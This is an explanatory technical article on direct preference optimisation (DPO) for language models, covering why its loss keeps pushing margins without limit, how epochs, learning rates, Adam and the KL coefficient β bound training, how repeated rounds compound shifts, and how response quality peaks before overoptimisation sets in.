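# Early stopping and small epoch counts as the practical limit on preference training

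## Preference training and why its loss has no stopping point

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. Developers have already trained the model to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate good answers to typical requests (supervised fine-tuning). Neither step supplies much information about which of two passable answers people would prefer. Comparisons supply that information, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues observed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

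Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" (better) and the other "rejected" (worse). The labels may come from people or from another model. Human annotators compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, while GPT-4 judged the responses in UltraFeedback. Training adjusts the model so that chosen responses become more probable relative to rejected ones. A widely used method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does this by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the labels. For a single pair, the model can never reach a minimum of this loss, because making the chosen response still more probable relative to the rejected one always lowers it further.

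### Scores, comparisons and the reference model

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. A response is made of tokens (words or pieces of words), so its probability is a product of many numbers below one and is usually tiny. Researchers therefore work with its logarithm. The unit for natural logarithms is the nat, and adding one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

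Learning from comparisons requires an assumption about how judges make them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y). The probability that a judge picks response 1 over response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give even odds, while a response that leads by two points is picked 88% of the time, and one that leads by five, 99.3%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. The model is a simplification. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that score differences around any three responses must sum to zero, which rules out cyclic preferences and some consistently ordered ones.

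Before DPO, the standard route from pairs to a better model was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fitted a reward model, a separate network that outputs a score, by finding the scores that made the observed labels most likely. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the average score of the language model's own responses. The reward model is accurate only for responses resembling its training data, so the objective includes a penalty for wandering off:

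average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, the frozen copy of the language model from which preference training starts. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the trained model, and it is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the trained model put all its probability on one response to which the reference model gave a probability of 0.01, the KL divergence would be log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. The KL coefficient β sets the penalty per nat, and a higher value is meant to keep the trained model closer to the reference model.

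### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

DPO replaces the two stages with one fit. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the same penalised objective and ask which model would maximise it if the scores were known. For a given prompt, collecting terms turns the objective into

−β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x), with π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities of π* add up to one. The second term does not depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*. The ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the score. A small β makes these factors extreme.

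Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. The formula also runs backwards, however. Solving it for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term in Z(x) is identical for both responses and cancels. Writing y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, and putting the model in training in the place of π*, the difference is

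m = β · { log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] }

This is the margin: β times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Under Bradley-Terry the model's predicted probability of the observed label is σ(m), and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over pairs:

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

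The expression β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is called the implicit reward. Any language model, together with its reference model, defines this score for every response, and the margin is the difference between two such scores. Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling from the model.

The derivation of DPO starts from an explicit penalty on KL divergence, but the final loss keeps only β, as a multiplier inside the margin. The two formulations agree when the scores are fixed and finite. But DPO fits the scores and the model together, and Fisch, Zayats and colleagues argue in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) that when labels never conflict, β can slow the margin's growth but not change the limit it approaches.

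The margin is also purely relative, so it can grow either because the chosen response becomes more probable or because both responses become less probable and the rejected one falls faster. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when Pythia-410M, a small open model, was trained on Anthropic's data, the separation between the responses improved while both log-probabilities fell. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which the pair provides no information about.

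### What a margin costs

Every pair starts at m = 0 because the trained model and the reference model are initially identical. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −σ(−m), which is negative for every m, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss. The size of the slope, σ(−m), is the gradient weight, which determines how strongly a pair influences the next update.

| Margin m | Predicted probability of the label, σ(m) | Loss, log(1 + e^(−m)) | Gradient weight, σ(−m) |
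|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The weight falls quickly as the margin grows, and a pair at margin 10 has about one eleven-thousandth of the influence of a fresh pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without the weight could make the model degenerate. But the weight never reaches zero, and the formula sets no margin as sufficient.

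Dividing the margin by β gives the amount by which training has shifted the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so the same margin implies a tenfold larger shift when β is ten times smaller. At β = 0.1, a margin of 5 means a shift of 50 nats, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 × 10²¹. At β = 0.01, the shift is 500 nats. The change per token is smaller when the responses are long. If each response has 250 tokens and the change spreads evenly over both, 50 nats is 0.1 nat per token, which raises or lowers each token's probability by roughly a tenth, and 500 nats is 1 nat per token. These figures describe the change in one log-ratio for one pair, whereas KL divergence averages over everything the model might write.

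### How the margin grows with training time

At each training step, the software takes a batch of pairs, computes the gradient (the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest) and moves the model's parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate scales that move. An epoch is one complete pass over the training data, so with 64,000 pairs in batches of 64, an epoch takes 1,000 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

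The simplest possible case has one pair and one adjustable number, the margin itself. Let the steps become so small that they merge into continuous motion, an idealisation called gradient flow, and let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. The margin then rises at a speed equal to the gradient weight:

dm/dt = σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^m and integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives

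m + e^m − 1 = t

Reaching a margin of 2 takes 8.4 units of time, a margin of 5 about 152, a margin of 10 about 22,000, and a margin of 15 more than three million. Late in training, each further unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before, so the margin m is close to log t and the loss is close to 1/t. The margin has no ceiling and doubles between t = 152 and t = 22,000, though on a chart of the loss the run would look finished long before the end of that period.

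Training more parameters on a single pair changes how fast the margin grows but not the shape of its curve. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which training reweights the reference model's responses according to a fixed list of features. One gradient step on a pair moves the parameters along the difference between the two responses' features, by an amount proportional to the learning rate, β and the gradient weight. The margin therefore still rises at a speed proportional to σ(−m), with a constant that depends on the learning rate, the square of β and how different the two responses are.

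### Many pairs at once

With thousands of pairs and one set of parameters, an update that helps one pair may hurt another, so the margins need not all grow. Conflicting labels on the same comparison stop its margin from growing indefinitely. Wills and colleagues restate the standard result that, under logistic loss, the best prediction for a comparison is the log-odds of the preference, log [η / (1 − η)], where η is the probability that a judge favours the first response. The best margin is log 3, or about 1.1, if three judges in four favour that response, about 2.2 if nine in ten do, and infinite if all of them do.

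Preference datasets usually contain each comparison once, or at most a few times, so nearly every comparison is unanimous in the data, including those on which a second judge would have disagreed. Whether all the margins can grow together depends on the model. The data are linearly separable if a single direction of change in the parameters raises every margin. A network with far more parameters than pairs has more than enough freedom for such a direction to exist, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that on a finite set of pairs, under assumptions of this kind, the model can push every margin past any threshold. Perfect separability may not be necessary. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the logistic DPO loss can keep increasing margins when the labels are only nearly separable.

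Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove the general theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, using the same logistic loss for a linear classifier with a vector of weights w. They first show that no finite w minimises the loss if some vector classifies all the examples correctly. At any finite w, each example's contribution to the update has a positive component along that vector, so the contributions cannot cancel and the gradient is never zero. Yet gradient descent with a small enough learning rate must drive the gradient towards zero, which can only happen if w grows without limit.

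Their main theorem describes the growth:

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

The fixed vector ŵ points in the direction that maximizes the smallest margin in the dataset for a given length of w. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t in the rest. So the length of w grows like log t, as the margin did in the one-parameter case, while its direction converges to that of ŵ. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t for almost all datasets, because late in training nearly all of the gradient comes from the few examples with the smallest margins.

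Soudry and colleagues saw much the same in a real network, an image classifier that they trained for 4,000 epochs. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, but the length of the last layer's weights only roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5.

The theorem covers linear classifiers, so applying it to a language model requires an approximation. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, treat each margin as a linear function of the change in the parameters, which is reasonable while that change is small. DPO then becomes logistic regression with one feature vector per pair, and the theorem applies directly if the pairs are separable. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may fail during the training of large models. This leaves a gap in the argument, because the theorem concerns unlimited training and the approximation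 is safest near the start.

Their experiments suggest that the late phase can nonetheless begin early. They added up the gradient weight of each of 1,000 pairs over training and measured the top tenth's share of the total, which would be 10% if all pairs had equal weight. In two sizes of GPT-2, an old and small model, that share rose from 11% after one epoch to between 40% and 44% after 1,000. After three epochs, it reached 52% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 44% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The comparison is loose because the small and large models trained on different datasets. The measure also tracks how concentrated the weights are and gives little information about the size of the margins. But a concentration that took GPT-2 hundreds of epochs appeared in the 7-8B models within three, which a developer might well choose for an ordinary run.

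### Why Adam weakens the slowing

The logarithmic growth described above assumes plain gradient descent, where the step shrinks in proportion to the gradient. Most deep learning uses Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. If all the gradients shrink together, the numerator and denominator both shrink, and the step stays about the same size.

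*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) works out the consequences for a linear classifier that sees all its data at every step. While the gradients are much larger than ε, Adam's updates depend mostly on the gradient's sign and hardly on its size. Once the gradients are small compared with ε, the updates become proportional to them and growth becomes logarithmic. The default value of ε in PyTorch, a standard library for training networks, is 10⁻⁸.

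In the one-parameter example, steps of constant size would make the margin rise in a straight line. Going from 5 to 10 would take as long as going from 0 to 5, where gradient flow needs more than 140 times as long. The slowing would return only when the gradient weight had dropped to about 10⁻⁸, which happens at a margin of 18.4. Under gradient flow a margin of that size lies some 100 million time units away. (A unit of Adam's learning rate and a unit of plain gradient descent's do not measure the same thing, so only the shapes of the two curves bear comparison.)

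This idealised calculation probably overstates the effect in real training. Adam rescales updates by parameter and doesn't change the balance between pairs, so within one batch a pair at margin 10 still has a tiny fraction of the influence of a pair at margin 0. Adam does remove the overall slowdown that begins once most pairs have large margins. Batch size also matters. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches a different limiting direction from gradient descent, and does so in polynomial time for suitable learning-rate schedules. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that this direction can change when the optimiser processes one example per step. Preference training uses small batches, so neither the full-batch theory nor the one-example theory describes it exactly.

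Another result from Fan and Szepesvári is easier to apply. Over a stretch of training, Adam can move any single parameter by at most about the sum of the learning rates, plus a correction. The number of steps and the size of each one therefore limit how far the model can move, and a person chooses both.

### The missing end point

A larger margin does not always mean better responses, so increasing it without limit can do harm. In overoptimisation, further training improves the training objective while the true quality of responses falls. Researchers first described this in reinforcement learning against a separate reward model, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in DPO and two related methods. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in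 Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, add that the trained model may be worse than the one training started from.

Some researchers respond by replacing the logistic loss with one that has a finite target margin. Others do not fault the loss itself. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses preference pairs to update a model's factual knowledge, argues that training far past the optimum puts stored knowledge at risk, and explicitly rules out the shape of the loss as the cause. On this view, protecting that knowledge depends entirely on knowing when to stop training.

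Early stopping means ending training, or keeping an earlier checkpoint, before the training loss has reached its minimum. On separable pairs that minimum lies at infinity, so every finished DPO run on such pairs stopped early in this sense. Somebody either fixed the number of epochs and the learning rate in advance, or looked at several checkpoints afterwards and kept one.

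## What epoch counts, learning rates and the KL coefficient limit

The number of epochs, the number of preference pairs, the batch size, the learning rate and the KL coefficient β together determine the training budget, or how far a preference-training run can go. Published recipes often emphasize the epoch count, which is a poor measure of that budget on its own.

### The training budget

The epochs, pairs and batch size determine how many times the parameters move:

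steps = epochs × pairs / batch size

Developers rarely hold the learning rate constant. Most raise it from zero to a peak over the first few per cent of the steps (warmup) and then lower it back to zero. Whether the decline follows a straight line or half a cosine wave, the average rate over the run is half the peak, so the learning rates add up to

H = ½ × peak rate × steps

β enters the budget through the gradient. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-ratio shift (the margin divided by β) contains a factor β, and converting the shift back into a margin brings in a second one. For a single pair and plain gradient descent, the growth equation m + e^m − 1 = t then becomes

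m + e^m − 1 = c · β² · H

where the constant c is larger when the parameters can separate the two responses more easily. In this simplified case it makes no difference whether a larger H comes from more steps or from a higher rate. In a real dataset, extra epochs repeat old labels while extra pairs supply new ones, so two runs with equal budgets need not produce equally good models.

Most DPO runs use Adam or AdamW, which rescale the gradient and so cancel much of the factor β. H still matters because, under Fan and Szepesvári's bound, Adam can't move any parameter much further than the sum of the learning rates.

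The number of steps in a single epoch varies widely. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) maps results over many learning rates and values of β. At batch size 128, one epoch takes about 2,031 steps in its main runs and about 469 on UltraFeedback. The single-epoch training stages in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) range from 58 to 875 steps. The 875-step stage uses 7,000 pairs in batches of 8, while a stage with up to 9,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes about 281 steps.

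Even the same data can give different budgets if the batch size changes. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026), which tests a cheaper way of computing DPO updates, trains on 36,264 pairs for one epoch. That takes 1,133 updates at batch size 32 and 566 at batch size 64. The peak learning rate stays the same, so the larger batch halves H. For this reason, the paper warns against reading the two groups of runs as one controlled series.

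Some developers limit training only with a budget set before the run starts. *SP^2DPO* (2026) trains for one epoch and keeps the final checkpoint, with no early stopping or checkpoint selection.

### Published settings

*ZEPHYR* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential recipe from Hugging Face, trained 7-billion-parameter chat models with DPO for one to three epochs and used three for the final model. The Allen Institute for AI also used three epochs in *OLMo* (2024). Its later *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used one, following the earlier Tülu 3 recipe, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) did the same.

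Epoch counts vary in other papers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses two epochs. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) uses three for its DPO baselines, but trains each on only about 1,000 pairs.

| Source and model | Year | Pairs | Epochs | Batch size | Peak rate | β | Steps × peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunstall and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 2023 | 64,000 | 3 | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
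| *OLMo* | 2024 | – | 3 | – | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | – |
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | 2025 | – | 2 | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | – |
| Ettinger and colleagues, 7B Think | 2025 | 150,000 | 1 | 128 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 5, length-normalised | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Ettinger and colleagues, 32B Think | 2025 | 200,000 | 1 | 128 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5, length-normalised | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ettinger and colleagues, 7B Instruct | 2025 | 260,000 | 1 | 128 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5, length-normalised | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
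| *Olmo Hybrid*, 7B Instruct | 2026 | 259,922 | 1 | – | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5, length-normalised | – |
| *Towards Spec Learning*, Qwen 2.5 32B with LoRA | 2026 | 1,000 | 3 | 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last column has gaps because calculating it requires both the number of pairs and the batch size. LoRA, in the last row, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Its learning rate therefore applies to different parameters than the rate for full training, so products calculated from the two rates are only roughly comparable.

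The last column doesn't show that developers have cut preference training to a third since 2023 and 2024, although the epoch counts might suggest it. Zephyr trained for three epochs, but its product is only one and a half times that of Olmo 3's 7B Instruct model, which trained for one epoch on four times as many pairs.

The Olmo 3 rows show this more clearly, because epochs, batch size and β are the same in all of them. The 7B Instruct model took 260,000 / 128 ≈ 2,031 steps at a peak rate of 10⁻⁶, so steps times peak rate is about 0.0020. The 7B Think model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took 150,000 / 128 ≈ 1,172 steps at 8 × 10⁻⁸, for a product of about 0.000094. The first product is about 22 times the second, with a factor of 12.5 from the learning rate and 1.7 from the number of pairs.

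With Adam, this means that preference training could move each parameter by at most about 0.001 in the Instruct model and about 0.00005 in the Think model. These limits on parameter movement do not translate directly into limits on KL divergence. Reasoning models write much longer responses, so small changes per token can add up to a large change in the probability of a whole response.

Ettinger and colleagues set these budgets deliberately, because scores on some benchmarks fell when they trained on more pairs. They held the epoch count at one and tried many combinations of learning rate and dataset size to control the total amount of optimisation, so dataset size served as their stopping rule. Training on a smaller dataset differs from keeping an early checkpoint of a longer run in that the learning rate has fallen to zero by the end of the short run, but is still high at the early checkpoint.

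Such tuning has to be partly redone for each model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the institute's previous generation of models needed significantly higher learning rates than those in the Tülu 3 recipe, which was written for Llama 3.1.

### Why a β of 5 is not fifty times a β of 0.1

The β of 5 in the table belongs to a different loss. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses both versions and describes how they differ. Standard DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response. The length-normalised version used for the Olmo models divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in it, |y|, before comparing the two:

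m = β · { (1/|y_c|) · log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − (1/|y_r|) · log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] }

When both responses have the same length, this is the standard margin with β/|y| in place of β. A β of 5 then corresponds to a standard β of 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens, 0.02 for 250 tokens and 0.001 for 5,000 tokens, a length that is not unusual for a written-out chain of reasoning. If the chosen and rejected responses differ in length, no single standard β matches.

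So the number 5 alone does not show whether a run stayed closer to its reference model than one with β = 0.1. For typical responses of a few hundred tokens, 5 implies a smaller coefficient per nat than β = 0.1 does.

### Where β loses its force

In the penalised objective from which DPO is derived, a higher β always keeps the optimal model closer to the reference model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection as preferences approach certainty.

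A toy case shows how. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, that the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and that judges prefer the first with probability η. The best score difference under Bradley-Terry is log [η / (1 − η)]. The ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds by e raised to that difference divided by β, so its odds in favour of the first response are

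[η / (1 − η)]^(1/β)

With β = 1 and η = 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1 and the model gives the first response a probability of 90%. Raising β to 10, a very strict setting, lowers the probability to 55% and keeps the model close to its starting point. The coefficient constrains the model less as the judges become more certain. With β still at 10, the probability rises to 61% at η = 0.99 and to 80% at η = 0.999999. At η = 1 the odds are infinite, and the probability is 100% however large β is.

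Judges are rarely this certain, but datasets usually hold only one label for each comparison, which treats the preference as certain. If the data recorded a 90% preference faithfully, the best margin would be log 9, and the log-ratio shift would be limited to 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 11 nats at β = 0.2. With a single label, the best margin is infinite, so neither value of β sets a finite limit on the shift.

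Conservative DPO restores the missing uncertainty by assuming that every label has a fixed probability of being wrong. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) lists the slope of this loss along with those of DPO and nine other related losses. If the assumed probability is 10%, the slope reaches zero at a margin of log 9, even for a pair with a single label.

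An older pipeline with a separate reward model suffers less from the problem, because the reward model outputs finite scores and the KL penalty only has to offset a finite gain. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so only the length of training and the competition among pairs limit how far a unanimous label can shift the model's probabilities.

The available experiments supporting the argument are small. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO was prone to overfitting on a synthetic bandit, a toy problem with a fixed set of actions in place of text. Their alternative loss, which has a finite target, could avoid this. In a language model, a label also affects similar comparisons, where other judges may have disagreed. The extreme conclusion therefore holds only if the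 model has enough capacity and training to fit each label individually.

### What β still controls in a run of fixed length

The argument concerns the end point of training, which no real run reaches. In a run of fixed length, a larger β has two opposing effects on how far the model moves. It strengthens the early updates, but it also makes the gradient weight decline after a smaller shift, because each nat of shift counts for more.

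The equation m + e^m − 1 = c · β² · H shows how the two effects combine. The table below varies only β, with c and H fixed so that a run with β = 0.1 ends at a margin of 2. The last two columns give the shift that unlimited training would approach.

| β | Final margin, fixed run, unanimous label | Final shift (nats), fixed run, unanimous label | Limiting shift (nats), 90% preference | Limiting shift, unanimous label |
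|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 | 220 | infinite |
| 0.03 | 0.34 | 11 | 73 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 20 | 22 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 14 | 7.3 | infinite |
| 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 2.2 | infinite |

With a faithful 90% preference and unlimited time, the shift falls steadily as β rises, as the usual account of β predicts. In the fixed run, the shift first rises with β and then falls. Setting the derivative of the shift, m/β, to zero gives (m − 2)(e^m − 1) = 0, so the shift is largest at the β for which the run ends at a margin of exactly 2. Below that value, lowering β keeps the model closer to the reference model because the updates are too weak to move it far.

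Kruzhilov derives a similar curve by a different route and then finds it in real training. His model assumes that learning on a pair effectively stops when the slope of the loss falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for noise, the declining learning rate and the limited number of steps. The slope with respect to the shift has size β · σ(−m). Setting it equal to τ and solving for the shift gives

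shift = (1/β) · log (β/τ − 1)

for β above 2τ. At or below 2τ the slope is too small from the start, and the model never leaves the reference model. The shift is largest at about 4.6τ and declines beyond it.

In his main experiment, he trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, using plain gradient descent on small batches. Training was slow at the two smallest values of β, 0.0005 and 0.001, and at 0.0005 the model stayed close to its starting point. The final KL divergence on held-out prompts peaked at 0.83 nats per token with β = 0.002 and was 0.54 with β = 0.01. A denser sweep, up to β = 0.3, showed the same rise and fall.

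Most published values of β for the standard loss lie well to the right of that peak. In that region, a higher β led to a smaller departure within the same number of steps, even though the labels were of the kind that makes the theoretical limit infinite. This result is compatible with Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument, because β limits how far a run of a given length gets, but less effectively as the run gets longer. In the toy calculation, ten times the budget at β = 0.1 raises the shift from 20 nats to 44, and then doubling β to 0.2 lowers it only to 29.

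The peak's location depends on the learning rate and the optimiser, so 0.002 is not a general threshold. Adam rescales the gradient, which hides much of the effect, although Kruzhilov still saw training weaken under AdamW when β was very small. All his runs used LoRA on models of at most 4 billion parameters, and it is still unclear whether the curve looks the same in full training of a large model.

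The interaction between β and the learning rate also makes it hard to tell from the loss how far a run has moved the model from the reference model. The loss depends only on the margin, and the same margin corresponds to a larger shift when β is smaller. Kruzhilov compared two runs on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, the other with β = 0.02 and half that rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which another language model judges the responses, differed by about 14 percentage points. A comparison of the same kind on HelpSteer3 showed a tenfold difference in KL divergence.

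### A collapse at low β

In one case, the usual precautions failed and raising β fixed the problem. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether DPO and other methods could steer language models towards values that many people hold but the models seldom express. They distinguished traditional from secular-rational values, and survival values (economic and physical security) from self-expression values (individual autonomy). For each of the four, they trained models to prefer responses reflecting those values, then measured how often the trained model beat the original.

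Their DPO runs used β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, forty times the peak rate Zephyr used. The 70-billion-parameter model they trained towards self-expression values collapsed into counting and repetition. They raised β to 0.2 for that run alone.

At β = 0.05 a margin of 2 corresponds to a shift of 40 nats, and at β = 0.2 to a shift of 10. The remedy therefore fits the view that β limits how far the model moves from the reference in practice. But the learning rate was also high, and a lower rate or fewer steps might have worked equally well, so we can't tell from this remedy alone which of the two settings was at fault.

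The epoch count would not have indicated a problem. Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which generally came from the first epoch, so their training would usually be described as short, with early stopping. The same β was acceptable for their other models, so it was not low enough to cause collapse by itself. The problem was obvious from the output, which was a string of numbers.

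### How repeated rounds add up

All the limits so far apply to a single run, but developers may train in several rounds. After each round, they can generate fresh responses from the improved model and collect new labels for the next. They then have to decide whether to keep the original reference model throughout or reset it at the start of each round to the previous round's model.

A reset wipes the record of earlier movement. The trained model and the new reference model are identical at that moment, so every margin returns to zero and every gradient weight returns to one half. β then limits the distance from the last round's model, with no regard to how far that model had already moved. For any response, the total change over K rounds is the sum of the changes in each:

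log [π_K(y|x) / π_0(y|x)] = log [π_1(y|x) / π_0(y|x)] + … + log [π_K(y|x) / π_(K−1)(y|x)]

Suppose each round reaches the ideal model for the same finite scores r(x, y). The first round multiplies the original probabilities by e^(r/β), up to a constant, and each later round multiplies the previous result by the same factor. After K rounds the total factor is e^(K·r/β), the same as for a single round with a coefficient of β/K. For example, ten rounds at β = 0.1 produce the same model as one round at β = 0.01.

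KL divergence from the original model can grow faster than the number of rounds. If the scores of the original model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, one ideal round with KL coefficient β moves the model s²/(2β²) nats from the original. K rounds move it K² times as far if the reference is reset to the latest model after each round. For example, five rounds that each move the model 2 nats from the previous one leave it 50 nats from the original.

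Short training does not prevent the accumulation, because each reset of the reference model also restores the gradient weight, which shrinks as the margin grows. If each round of plain gradient descent on a single pair is long enough to raise the margin from zero to 5, four rounds with the original reference model would raise it to only about 6.4, because the later rounds would start with a tiny gradient weight. With a reset before each round, the four rounds would move the log-probability ratio by the equivalent of a margin of 20.

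These calculations assume that every round pushes the model in the same direction, so they are closer to a worst case than a forecast. New labels may correct the excesses of an earlier round, and rounds with different goals may partly cancel each other out. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, for instance, trains on different kinds of preference in sequence, such as coherence and verbosity, for one epoch each at β = 0.3. If successive rounds moved the model in unrelated directions, the KL divergence would grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds rather than the square of that number.

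A consistent bias in the labels would not cancel in this way. If judges favour longer or more flattering answers in every round, each round adds to the same shift. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor sees K small changes. To measure the total shift, the developer has to keep the original model and compute the KL divergence from it.

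## When response quality peaks during training

The number of steps, the learning rate and β determine how far a run can move a model from its reference model. To find out how far it should move, researchers score responses from several checkpoints, or from several models trained with different settings. When overoptimisation occurs, response quality rises and then falls while the training objective keeps improving. Researchers may plot quality against training time, the number of preference pairs or the KL divergence from the reference model. A single score from the end of a run can't reveal this rise and fall, because a mediocre result may come from too much training or too little.

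Overfitting the training pairs is a different problem from declining response quality, and either can occur without the other. A model overfits when it predicts the labels it trained on much better than the labels on held-out pairs, which developers can check without reading any responses. The Zephyr model overfitted its pairs and still improved. In an experiment on Reddit summaries, some models got worse within the first epoch, before any pair had come up twice, so memorising repeated pairs cannot explain their decline.

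### A peak within the first epoch

The Reddit experiment comes from Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 study of overoptimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts. Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning on summaries. Preference training then took one epoch over 92,000 pairs in batches of 128, with a learning rate that rose to 5 × 10⁻⁷ over the first 150 steps. At each model size, they tried seven values of β and three losses:

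| Method | Loss for a pair with margin m | Margin at which the loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−m)) | none |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | (m − 1)² | 1 |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 or more |

GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written summaries in the dataset. The researchers randomised the order of each pair because language-model judges tend to favour one position.

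For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With low values of β, which allow a large KL divergence, most runs reached their best win rate after about 25% of the epoch, then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of the epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 steps, so the best checkpoint came only about 30 steps after the learning rate reached its full value. But Rafailov and colleagues saved only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak could have come much earlier or later.

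The win rates are also noisy. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip between two checkpoints may be due to chance. The evidence for a hump is that it recurs across losses and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues also found it with DPO and SLiC in a different model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

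SLiC's results suggest that DPO's unlimited margin is not the only cause. A pair stops influencing SLiC training once its margin reaches 1, yet SLiC performed much like DPO. At β = 0.01, a margin of 1 still permits a shift of 100 nats. IPO, which penalises margins above 1, was less prone to overoptimisation and generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β.

### The shape of the curve

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for reinforcement learning against a separate reward model. With a and b as constants, and d as the square root of the KL divergence, it is

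R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

The quantity R stands for quality and equals zero at d = 0, so it is easiest to read as the gain over the reference model. For small d the gain grows with distance, and the logarithm later outweighs the constant a and pulls the curve down. Setting the derivative, a − b log d − b, to zero puts the peak at

d* = e^(a/b − 1)

where the gain is b · d*. At s times that distance, the remaining share of the best gain is s · (1 − log s), whatever the values of a and b.

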